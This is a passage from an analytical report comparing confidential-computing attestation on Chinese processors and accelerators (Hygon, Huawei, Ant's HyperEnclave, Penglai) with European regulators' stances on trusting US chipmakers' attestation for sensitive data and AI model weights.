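| Vendor's root and signing keys | ARK and ASK | HRK and HSK |
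| Key unique to the chip | CEK | CEK |
| Key that represents the server | PEK | PEK |
| Optional key of the server's owner | OCA | OCA |
| Signatures | RSA and Western elliptic curves | SM2 |
| Hash | SHA-2 | SM3 |
| Memory encryption | AES | SM4 |
| When a customer can attest | At launch | Also while the machine is running |

SM2, SM3 and SM4 are Chinese national standards for signatures, hashes and encryption. All three are public and have also become international standards, so a foreign verifier can use them. Hygon's library gets them from OpenSSL, a free cryptography package that much of the internet relies on. Switching to these algorithms satisfies Chinese rules and removes any worry about American standards, but it doesn't affect who can issue a false certificate.

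### One Hygon attestation

The steps below combine Hygon's code with the way the same keys work in AMD's original design:

1. The virtual machine prepares 64 bytes of data, which include the checker's challenge, and a 16-byte random number. It hashes both with SM3 and sends the request to the coprocessor.
2. The coprocessor writes a report containing these values, the hash of the virtual machine at launch, an identifier and version chosen by the machine's owner, and the policy the owner set.
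3. It signs the report with the PEK, using SM2, and attaches the PEK's certificate and the chip's serial number.
4. The verifier obtains the certificates for the HSK and for this chip's CEK. It already has the root certificate, because Hygon builds a copy into the library.
5. The verifier checks each signature in turn:

HRK → HSK → CEK → PEK → report

6. It compares the launch hash with the expected value and confirms that the policy forbids debugging.

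In the first version of the report, the coprocessor scrambles most fields by combining them with a four-byte random number, but it includes that number in the same report, so anyone can reverse the scrambling. It also adds a keyed checksum for the attached certificate, but anyone can calculate the key from the report. Neither feature does any harm, but the security comes entirely from the signatures.

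More importantly, the first report format doesn't state which firmware version the coprocessor is running. The owner's policy can set a minimum version, but the coprocessor itself enforces that minimum. With version 1.4 of the firmware's interface, Hygon introduced a longer report that includes a signed build number, along with registers for measurements made after launch.

AMD's later VCEK depends on the firmware version, but in Hygon's scheme the build number is only a field in the report. An attacker who extracted a chip's keys through flawed firmware could write in whatever number the verifier required. Hygon's policy does have a field for the CEK version, which suggests the company can issue new generations of chip keys. The library does not show whether a firmware update triggers this.

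Hygon also inherited AMD's design from the Naples period. Buhren and colleagues extracted CEKs from three Naples processors. Hygon may have fixed the flaws they used, but there appears to be no public test of whether it did.

### Huawei's processors

Huawei's Kunpeng server processors use Arm cores. Arm's older security feature, TrustZone, divides a processor into a normal world and a secure world. Arm designed it for small trusted programs rather than whole virtual machines. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) supports whole virtual machines, but server chips with it have been slow to arrive.

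*virtCCA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Huawei and Chinese universities, presents a system that imitates CCA on existing chips. The system runs confidential virtual machines in TrustZone's secure world, under a small piece of firmware called the TrustZone Management Monitor (TMM). The hypervisor still decides when to create a machine and how much memory it gets, but it must call the TMM to carry out these decisions. TrustZone's hardware can mark only eight regions of memory as secure, far too few for many virtual machines that keep changing size, so the system reserves one large block when the server starts and the TMM divides it up. On chips with Arm's newer virtualisation support, virtCCA slowed demanding real-world programs by less than 29.7 percent.

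The design relies on access control rather than memory encryption and assumes that attackers have no physical access to the machine, so it doesn't protect against someone who taps the memory bus. Huawei (2025) says in a security white paper that Kunpeng will move to full CCA as Arm's hardware support matures.

A virtCCA attestation has two linked parts. A permanent key in the chip's root of trust signs the first part, which describes the firmware and includes a hash of the TMM's public key. The TMM's key then signs the second part, which describes the virtual machine. According to the virtCCA paper, the permanent key and its certificate go into the platform during manufacture, through a certificate authority. If the factory injects the private key, it could keep a copy, as with OpenTitan.

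To check a report, Kunpeng's verifier sends a hash of the chip's public key to a remote attestation server. The server returns the certificates and the expected firmware measurements, while the user calculates only the expected measurement of the virtual machine. Outsiders would also have trouble inspecting that firmware, because Kunpeng's *Environment Requirements* tells customers to contact Huawei's technical support for the package that contains the TMM.

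### Confidential computing on AI accelerators

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) is a research design from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich for Huawei's Ascend NPUs, which are accelerators designed for neural networks. NVIDIA's system needs a confidential virtual machine on the host's processor, whereas *ASCEND-CC* puts the trust boundary at the NPU, so the AI company doesn't need to trust the host at all. The company sends the model and data encrypted, and the NPU decrypts them in memory that the host cannot reach.

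Huawei's white paper describes a similar product. The NPU isolates its memory from the host's software and administrators, clears it before switching users, and uses its own hardware root of trust to report its identity and measurements. Huawei also offers to combine Ascend with Kunpeng and protect the connection between them.

Another option, PMCC, keeps model weights in a scrambled form that only a particular NPU can use. Huawei reports that PMCC reduces performance by about 5 percent when it protects the weights and by under 1 percent when it protects only users' data.

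Hygon has an accelerator too, the DCU. Hygon's library collects a separate report from every DCU in a server and checks a slightly shorter chain:

HRK → HSK → CEK → report

The processor and the accelerator thus share Hygon's root key. An AI company using both depends on one chipmaker instead of two, but anyone who stole that key could forge the evidence for both. The library shows how a DCU proves its identity but not how well it keeps a model's weights from the host.

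Some Chinese systems still combine a domestic processor with an American accelerator. *在机密虚机中使用GPU搭配vLLM推理框架部署Llama2大模型* (张, 2025), a guide on Kunpeng's developer site, explains how to run Meta's Llama 2 model in a Kunpeng confidential virtual machine with a GPU. Kunpeng's *Enabling Confidential Device Passthrough* lists NVIDIA's A100 and L20 GPUs as compatible but says the feature does not support device authentication. The virtual machine therefore can't use this feature to check that the GPU is genuine, and a dishonest operator might be able to connect a different device and collect the model's weights.

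### HyperEnclave: isolation without the processor's keys

Ant Group's researchers published HyperEnclave in 2022. It needs only the ordinary virtualisation features that server processors have had for years. When the server starts, its Linux system loads a small hypervisor called RustMonitor, which then moves Linux into a guest virtual machine. RustMonitor creates enclaves whose memory Linux cannot access.

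The evidence comes from the server's TPM, which signs hashes of the startup software, including RustMonitor. RustMonitor signs the measurement of each enclave with its own key, which the TPM's evidence covers. A verifier follows the chain from the TPM maker's certificate to the enclave without using any key from Intel, AMD or Hygon.

HyperEnclave makes forgery by the processor's maker much harder because its attestation doesn't rely on the maker's keys. The processor is still part of the trusted computing base, however. RustMonitor's isolation fails if the processor doesn't execute instructions correctly, and a microcode backdoor could still expose an enclave's contents. The TPM maker can certify a false TPM, just as AMD could certify a false processor. HyperEnclave also needs processor support to encrypt memory, and the 2022 prototype used AMD's memory encryption.

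Its biggest advantage is that outsiders can examine RustMonitor, the part that isolates enclaves. RustMonitor is small and written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. In 2024 a separate team published a mathematical proof that its page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach, keep enclaves separate. The proof covers only the memory code of an early prototype, so it does not extend to the whole system or to the version Ant runs.

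CNCF points out that HyperEnclave protects individual programs, as Intel's SGX does, which makes it awkward to combine with TDX or SEV-SNP. According to OpenAnolis, developers can reduce this difficulty with Occlum, a software layer that runs unmodified Linux programs on either SGX or HyperEnclave.

### Phytium and Penglai

Phytium, a state-backed company, designs Arm processors that are common in Chinese government computers. It has published a security architecture, PSPA, which covers trusted startup, key storage, cryptography and a TrustZone-based TEE. These features are enough to protect passwords or keys on one machine, but they don't show that Phytium has a service that lets a remote AI company check a confidential virtual machine. Phytium is a founding member of OpenAnolis, but none of the five confidential computing platforms in OpenAnolis's white paper is Phytium's. They are Hygon's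 CSV, Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV and Arm's CCA.

Penglai comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and runs on RISC-V, an instruction set anyone may use without a licence. A small monitor with the highest privileges creates the enclaves. In a 2021 paper, its developers added two hardware features, one to protect the tables that map memory and one to detect tampering with the memory's contents. Their prototype supported thousands of enclaves at once and up to 512 GB of protected memory.

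Penglai's monitor is open source, and a chipmaker could publish the processor's design too. This makes Penglai the most interesting of the six projects for a state that wants independence from both American and Chinese vendors. But someone would still have to manufacture the chip and certify its key, and no server processor with Penglai's new hardware appears to be on the market.

### The rules behind adoption

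China's policy of replacing foreign technology in government and important industries is known as Xinchuang. OpenAnolis says that this policy, together with rules on data security, creates a demand for processors whose root of trust is under domestic control. Several sets of rules contribute:

| Date | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Cryptography Law takes effect | Certain operators of critical infrastructure must use approved commercial cryptography and have it assessed |
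| July 2023 | Revised regulations on commercial cryptography take effect | More detailed rules on testing, certification and use |
| December 2023 | Government procurement standards and a list of "safe and reliable" processors | Agencies favour listed chips, which include Hygon's, Huawei's and Phytium's |
| August 2025 | Rules on cryptography in critical infrastructure take effect | Operators must plan, build and run approved cryptography together with their systems |
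| November 2025 | Guidance on state-funded data centres, reported by Reuters | New projects must use domestic AI chips |

The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that the procurement standards would phase Intel and AMD out of government computers and servers, and that state-owned companies had until 2027 to make a similar change. According to Reuters, the 2025 guidance also required data centres less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Beijing has not published that guidance, so its scope is unclear. It applies to state-funded data centres, so it may not conflict with Beijing's later approval of some H200 purchases by private companies.

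None of these rules requires confidential computing. The procurement list covers processors, and an agency can buy a Hygon server without turning on CSV. The cryptography rules affect confidential computing more directly, because a bank that wants to process keys or customer data inside a TEE needs the TEE to support approved algorithms. Kunpeng's guide to a cryptography module for its TEE gives the example of a bank using SM4 to encrypt data it exchanges with another institution (Kunpeng, 2026). Kunpeng's TEE is a licensed function that the operator has to activate.

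### Who uses these systems, and who has tested them?

There is reasonable evidence that people use Hygon's CSV. CNCF's design is in production, and Alibaba Cloud has published a design for running containers (packaged applications) inside CSV virtual machines. Support for the newest generation, CSV3, has lagged. In December 2024, a Hygon developer reported that OpenAnolis's 6.6 kernel could not yet request CSV3 attestations and proposed adding that support (wojiaohanliyang, 2024, *Support attestation in Hygon CSV3 Guest*).

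Ant's 2022 paper says the company uses HyperEnclave for real privacy-preserving work. Huawei says its Celia assistant runs models in Ascend's protected environment when a request is too demanding for the phone. It also says cloud customers use its QingTian enclaves for key management, digital wallets and AI inference, but it doesn't name those customers or say how many there are.

Huawei's QingTian resembles AWS's Nitro. Huawei's hypervisor isolates and measures the enclave, and a Huawei certificate authority signs the result, according to Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification*. Huawei plans to divide the root of trust among several components, so that one failure would not compromise a whole cluster. That would help against a broken or stolen component, but Huawei would presumably still control all of them.

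American attestation is also still used in China. Alibaba Cloud's *构建异构机密计算环境* describes a confidential GPU server that adds a GPU to an Intel TDX virtual machine. It mentions NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, so the GPU is evidently NVIDIA's. Alibaba Cloud, one of China's largest cloud companies, thus offers a confidential AI service that depends on two American chipmakers.

Independent security analysis is the weakest part of the record. There seems to be no public review of CSV3, Kunpeng's TMM or Ascend's TEE comparable to those of Intel's TDX. Huawei says that some of Ascend's startup and security firmware has passed Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, at levels 4 and 5, but the firmware it lists does not include the component that isolates the NPU's memory.

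The closest independent study of Huawei's technology concerns phones. In 2020 researchers at a German university examined TrustedCore, the TrustZone system on several Huawei models, and found severe flaws in its design and code. Kunpeng's server firmware is different software, so these findings are weak evidence about its security. But they suggest that a Chinese TEE may have few known flaws because few outsiders have looked for them.

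### Chinese keys under Chinese law

Hygon and Huawei offer a real improvement for a Chinese bank or ministry worried about the US government. No American company certifies the chips or signs their security firmware, and the US government cannot order Hygon to issue a false certificate. It would have to steal a key, recruit an insider or find a flaw.

The single point of trust has moved to a Chinese company, which is subject to the National Intelligence Law. A customer worried about the Chinese government is therefore worse off with Hygon than with AMD. Huawei concentrates trust even further when it designs the processor and accelerator, signs their firmware and runs the cloud. HyperEnclave splits some of that trust between the makers of the processor and the TPM, but if both are Chinese, the same government can pressure both.

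Foreign verifiers can process Chinese attestation evidence. Hygon's root certificate and verification code are public, and CNCF's design builds on Trustee, the open-source verifier. Huawei Cloud publishes instructions in English for verifying its enclaves. But no government or major AI company outside China is publicly known to release model weights or sensitive data based on a Hygon or Huawei attestation.

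American export policy gives foreign companies another reason to avoid Chinese chips. Huawei, Hygon and Phytium are all on the Entity List, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips without permission, even outside the United States, could violate its rules. A company satisfied with Huawei's security might still avoid Huawei hardware to protect its supply of NVIDIA chips.

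## Do Europe and other buyers accept US-vendor attestation?

France's cybersecurity agency and Germany's data protection authorities recommend confidential computing as an extra layer of security, but not as a reason to use a cloud provider the customer distrusts. Switzerland's cybersecurity centre is more favourable. Some buyers already depend on the technology. Germany's electronic patient record, for example, runs on Intel's confidential computing processors. France's strictest cloud certification relies on a European operator rather than on confidential computing, but it doesn't cover the American processors in that operator's servers.

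### ANSSI's four attackers

ANSSI published its position paper in October 2025. It tells customers to decide whom they need protection from, and distinguishes four kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | What the attacker can do | What ANSSI concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Exploit flaws in the isolation between virtual machines | Ordinary virtual machines should be adequate, but confidential ones add a useful layer |
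| A malicious administrator | Start, alter and read the customer's virtual machines | Confidential computing is the only hardware protection on sale, but it has serious limits |
| Someone with physical access, such as a malicious cloud provider | Tap the memory and extract secrets from the chip | Vendors do not claim to stop this |
| The manufacturer, its suppliers, or someone with great power to coerce them | Copy the private keys stored in the hardware | Vendors do not claim to stop this |

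The last row includes a chipmaker acting under a government order. ANSSI doesn't accuse Intel or AMD of misusing their keys, but its paper gives French customers no assurance that an American chipmaker's attestation is safe from the US government.

ANSSI also concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a malicious administrator who actively targets a particular customer, even though malicious administrators are the main attackers it is meant to stop. One reason is that operating systems normally trust the hardware they run on. In a confidential virtual machine, the potentially hostile hypervisor imitates some of that hardware, and researchers have used unexpected signals from the hypervisor to change what the protected software does. ANSSI therefore advises customers whose provider may be hostile to find another one or to use dedicated hardware in a place they control.

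Key management can undo the protection as well. Many customers keep their keys in the cloud provider's own key service, so they still have to trust the provider. Uploading their own keys to that service doesn't help, because the provider still handles them. A separate key service solves this problem, but then the application stops if either company's systems fail. ANSSI also warns about "confidential services", which a provider runs for many customers and says are inside a TEE. It believes customers can never meaningfully attest these services.

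None of the platforms from Intel, AMD or Arm had gone through a Common Criteria evaluation when ANSSI wrote the paper. Nobody had written the requirements that such an evaluation would need for this kind of remote attestation. A French buyer therefore had no official certificate to rely on.

ANSSI finds that confidential computing alone cannot meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French certification for cloud services. That section covers protection from non-European law, so an American cloud company cannot satisfy it just by adding TDX or SEV-SNP. ANSSI still recommends turning on confidential virtual machines where they are available, because they make some attacks harder.

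### A European operator on American processors

France's SecNumCloud certification has about 1,200 checkpoints, which cover the provider's nationality, ownership and management as well as its technical security. The French government has had to use cloud services by default for new digital projects since 2021, and *Trusted Cloud* (Szczepanski, 2026) calls SecNumCloud the cornerstone of the country's approach. The government told the National Assembly that certified operators are not supposed to be subject to other countries' extraterritorial laws.

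The law that worries buyers most is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. Testifying under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026, ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, explained that ordinary encryption doesn't solve this because a cloud has to hold the decryption key while it processes the data, so the provider can get at both (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). Confidential computing is meant to remove that access, but he considers it neither reliable enough nor widely enough applicable. SecNumCloud therefore requires a European operator and relies on it to protect customers from everyone else, but doesn't protect them from the operator itself.

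Strubel also said that France applies this test to allies because some technology choices last 20 or 30 years, and nobody can guarantee that today's alliances will last as long. He would rather consider what a foreign state could do to France than what it currently wants to do.

In December 2025 S3NS became the first provider to get SecNumCloud certification for a cloud based on an American company's platform. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes S3NS as a joint venture that operates technology supplied by Google. Thales, a French defence and technology company, controls the venture. According to StorageNewsletter, only S3NS employees run the service, in French data centres, and they quarantine and analyse Google's updates before installing them. Strubel said they can also read the source code, although he acknowledged that this does not reveal every flaw.

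S3NS can check Google's software far more closely than most customers can. It can't check the processor as closely, because Intel's and AMD's microcode is closed. It could delay a suspicious firmware update but could not read the source to find out what the update does.

SecNumCloud does not fill this gap. It certifies things such as the cloud's architecture, encryption and legal structure, but not the processor, according to Techzine. Aurélien Francillon, who advises on cloud security at France's Académie des Technologies, told Techzine that there is "no direct requirement to prevent firmware backdoors". Providers must analyse their risks and monitor outsiders' access, but most requirements concern the organisation rather than the hardware.

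In January 2026, Strubel had acknowledged that every cloud service relies on components whose design and updates Europe doesn't fully control. He dismissed as fantasy the idea that only providers like S3NS have this problem, and called SecNumCloud "a cybersecurity tool, not an industrial policy tool". His answer is aimed at critics such as Alexandre Loubet, a member of parliament. In his Assemblée nationale written question, *Renforcer la souveraineté numérique de la France*, Loubet objects that S3NS and Bleu, a similar venture, still depend on American technology.

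Both men are right about the facts. A certified operator can refuse an American demand for its customers' data, and Google doesn't run the service, so it can't simply switch it off. But Strubel told the inquiry that if American companies stopped supplying updates for a long time, security would quickly deteriorate in every kind of cloud. LSTI, which carries out the evaluations, promises people "total protection" for their data in *What is the SecNumCloud Qualification?*, but Strubel describes the scheme much more modestly.

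### Switzerland is more confident than Germany

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre is more positive about the technology. Its brief *Confidential computing* (2025, revised in May of that year) says there is no technical security reason to avoid it and recommends it for security-critical applications wherever possible and affordable. It also says confidential computing contributes to digital sovereignty because it makes customers less dependent on the cloud provider.

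The Swiss brief acknowledges that customers then depend on the TEE's vendor instead. It says that collusion between a vendor and a cloud provider against a customer would be extremely difficult and even harder to keep secret. That is a reasonable view of two companies acting on their own, but the brief does not discuss a government that can give orders to both, which is the harder case for a Swiss customer using American suppliers. The brief also appeared some months before TEE.fail showed how cheaply someone with physical access could extract attestation keys.

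Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, which meet as the DSK, are more sceptical. DSK's *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), a June resolution, objects to advertising that says the technology keeps data secret even from the cloud operator. The authorities recommend the technology as protection against other customers and individual dishonest employees, but tell organisations to assume that the operator, as a company, can still access the data.

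The resolution also gives examples of how legal pressure could defeat the technology. An operator might have to let a third party handle the hardware, or might have to hand over or replace keys and certificates stored on it. The authorities add that the promised protection disappears if the customer does not trust the manufacturer's assurances.

The Swiss and German authorities disagree about whether a customer may assume that a cloud provider using a TEE cannot reach the data. The Swiss NCSC writes that the provider fundamentally cannot, and so isn't responsible if somebody compromises the data, while the German DSK presumes that the provider can reach it. Given the physical attacks, the German assumption is safer, at least for a customer who distrusts the whole provider and not just one of its staff.

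The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, has taken a less specific position. In *Fragenkatalog, hier* (2019), it told the German parliament that Germany and Europe depended heavily on the United States for software and on China for hardware. In November 2025, it issued a joint statement on cloud sovereignty with its French counterpart. According to ANSSI's summary (2025), both agencies consider growing reliance on non-European technology a significant liability. This position concerns technology suppliers in general and leaves open whether the BSI would accept an Intel or AMD attestation for sensitive data.

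### Intel processors in German healthcare

Germany's electronic patient record (ePA) holds the medical documents of millions of people. gematik, the agency responsible for the country's digital health network, requires the ePA's servers to process readable data only in a TEE. Kurtze (2025) explains on gematik's blog that this keeps individual employees of the operator from seeing the data.

Edgeless Systems' *Case study* describes how the company and IBM met this requirement with Intel processors. The company's software runs the sensitive applications in isolated environments and attests them, and its source code is available for inspection. This account comes from a supplier, but gematik set the requirement. gematik's concept for the record includes attestation to detect tampering and a hardware security module to protect the TEE's keys.

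Two other German health services use SGX. Deutsche Telekom's *Digital Identity* describes digital health insurance and identity cards, which the company processes in SGX enclaves in German data centres. The company says that not even its own staff can see the data. Electronic prescriptions also depend on SGX, according to Kuntze's lecture slides, *Daten in der Gesundheitswirtschaft* (2025). Kuntze criticises this because the system processes the prescriptions unencrypted, so they are not protected all the way from doctor to pharmacy. The slides also call SGX broken and, since 2021, obsolete. Calling it obsolete goes too far, because manufacturers withdrew such features from consumer chips but kept them in servers.

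These systems show that German institutions will trust an American chipmaker's technology with very sensitive data when the servers are in Germany and the main danger is a dishonest employee, but not that anyone in Germany considers Intel safe from the US government. In a 2024 presentation on health computing, Andreas Berg proposed that gematik itself provide the attestation service. That would give a German public body control over which software the system accepts, but Intel would still certify the processors' keys. Berg also wanted a proper certification scheme for the technology, because existing cloud standards mostly cover organisational measures.

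### What the EU is deciding

The EU has tried for years to agree on a single security certification for cloud services. France wanted to reserve the highest level for European providers, as SecNumCloud does. In January 2026 the European Commission declined to do this, according to a Le Figaro report relayed by Ground News' *Europe undertakes to give up the protection of our most sensitive data* (2026). Strubel told the inquiry in April that the question was still open, because the Commission's revision of the Cybersecurity Act includes a way to address non-technical risks such as foreign laws.

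The Commission also has a Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which scores providers for public purchasing. Bastien Lachaud, another French member of parliament, questioned its scoring system in the Assemblée nationale's *Risque pour la souveraineté française concernant le cloud européen*. Strubel objects that a provider is either subject to a foreign law or not, but a scoring system treats this as only one item among many, so a provider could score well while remaining fully exposed to American orders. He would use certification to exclude the worst risks and a score to measure the remaining dependence.

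On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that no American provider could legally meet the proposal's standards, because of the CLOUD Act. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written with Zuzanna Warso, Irion (2026) expects the proposal to preserve the status quo, partly because it ties its rules to preserving public order, which limits how much of the public sector they can cover. Irion's reading is more useful for judging the market, since a strict standard changes little if few purchases have to meet it.

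The act was still going through the legislative process in mid-November, according to the European Parliament research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Many European organisations support it, while most critics are from outside the EU and consider it discriminatory. The act is meant to reduce dependence on foreign providers of cloud and AI computing. A European cloud company with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs would help reduce that dependence, but its customers would still check attestations against American root keys.

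Only a European processor with its own keys would change this. *EU reveals new plans to cut reliance on US and Chinese tech* (Hale, 2026) reports that the Commission updated its Chips Act in June 2026. The French company SiPearl is developing a server processor with Arm cores. But Francillon told Techzine that RISC-V, the licence-free alternative, would take decades to compete in data centres. John Goodacre, who worked on the first Arm server processors, said that Arm had needed nearly twenty years to gain a real foothold there.

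Besides making a competitively fast processor, a European chipmaker would have to build the isolation and attestation features, protect a root key, and persuade software developers to support its reports. Its customers would have to trust the company and the government with authority over it, just as Hygon's customers trust a Chinese company and the Chinese government.

### Trials, purchases and actual reliance

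Many organisations are still testing confidential computing. Cyberus Technology's *Confidential Computing in 2026* summarises interviews with more than 40 professionals from over 20 partner organisations. The largest group had run trials, rated the technology's readiness as medium, and expected to use it more widely within a few years. Attestation was among the hardest parts to get working properly. The interviewees came from the researchers' partners, so they may be more interested in the technology than the average buyer.

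A few AI companies clearly rely on US-vendor attestation. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, uses Intel's service to check attestations for its encrypted hosting, so it has accepted Intel as both root of trust and verifier, and its customers have to do the same.

It is harder to tell from chip purchases whether other governments accept US-vendor attestation. Sovereign AI projects in the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea use NVIDIA GPUs, but a GPU also works with its confidential mode turned off. A state that owns the data centre and employs the staff may see no need for attestation, since it has no outside operator to guard against. Its purchase shows that it depends on NVIDIA for supply, but would show that it accepts NVIDIA's attestation only if somebody relied on an attestation to release data or model weights. The same applies to a bank that buys servers with SEV-SNP or TDX.

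### Protection from the operator, or another American dependency?

Supporters of US-vendor attestation say that it protects customers from the cloud operator, including when a court orders the operator to hand over data. Critics reply that it merely exchanges dependence on an American cloud company for dependence on an American chipmaker. Each side is thinking of a different threat:

| Threat | American cloud with US-vendor attestation | Certified European operator with American processors |
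|---|---|---|
| A dishonest employee tries to read the data | Strong obstacle, if the customer checks all the software | The operator's own controls, plus attestation if the customer uses it |
| US authorities order the cloud company to hand over data | It has mostly ciphertext, but also the hardware and often part of the trusted software | The operator is outside the reach of the order |
| The operator attacks its own hardware | Little protection | Little protection, so the customer relies on the operator's honesty |
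| US authorities order the chipmaker to forge evidence or sign malicious firmware | No protection, and the cloud company could receive an order too | No protection from attestation, but someone must also deceive, recruit or hack the operator |
| American suppliers stop providing updates | Exposed | Exposed |

The supporters have the better argument about routine legal demands. Police and prosecutors use the CLOUD Act for ordinary criminal investigations, and a cloud company that receives a demand normally copies the data it has. If that data is encrypted, the authorities would need the company to attack its own servers or a chipmaker to forge a report to read it. They are unlikely to risk a chipmaker's reputation for an ordinary fraud case. Strubel is right that ordinary encryption doesn't protect against the CLOUD Act, but his objection to confidential computing is that the technology isn't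 good enough yet, which better products could change.

The critics have the better argument about intelligence agencies and the most valuable secrets. An agency that badly wanted a European company's AI model could try to pressure both an American chipmaker and an American cloud company. Better technology would not remove this danger, because it comes from who holds the keys.

However, customers of a European operator that uses Intel or AMD processors already depend on the chipmaker, even without attestation. Turning on SEV-SNP or TDX therefore adds protection against the operator's staff without introducing a new American supplier. The dependence grows only if attestation persuades a customer to use an operator it would otherwise have avoided.

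A European AI company with a valuable model is therefore safer if it combines a European operator with American attestation. Even with a forged attestation report, the US government would still have to get the encrypted weights from the operator, which it cannot openly command.
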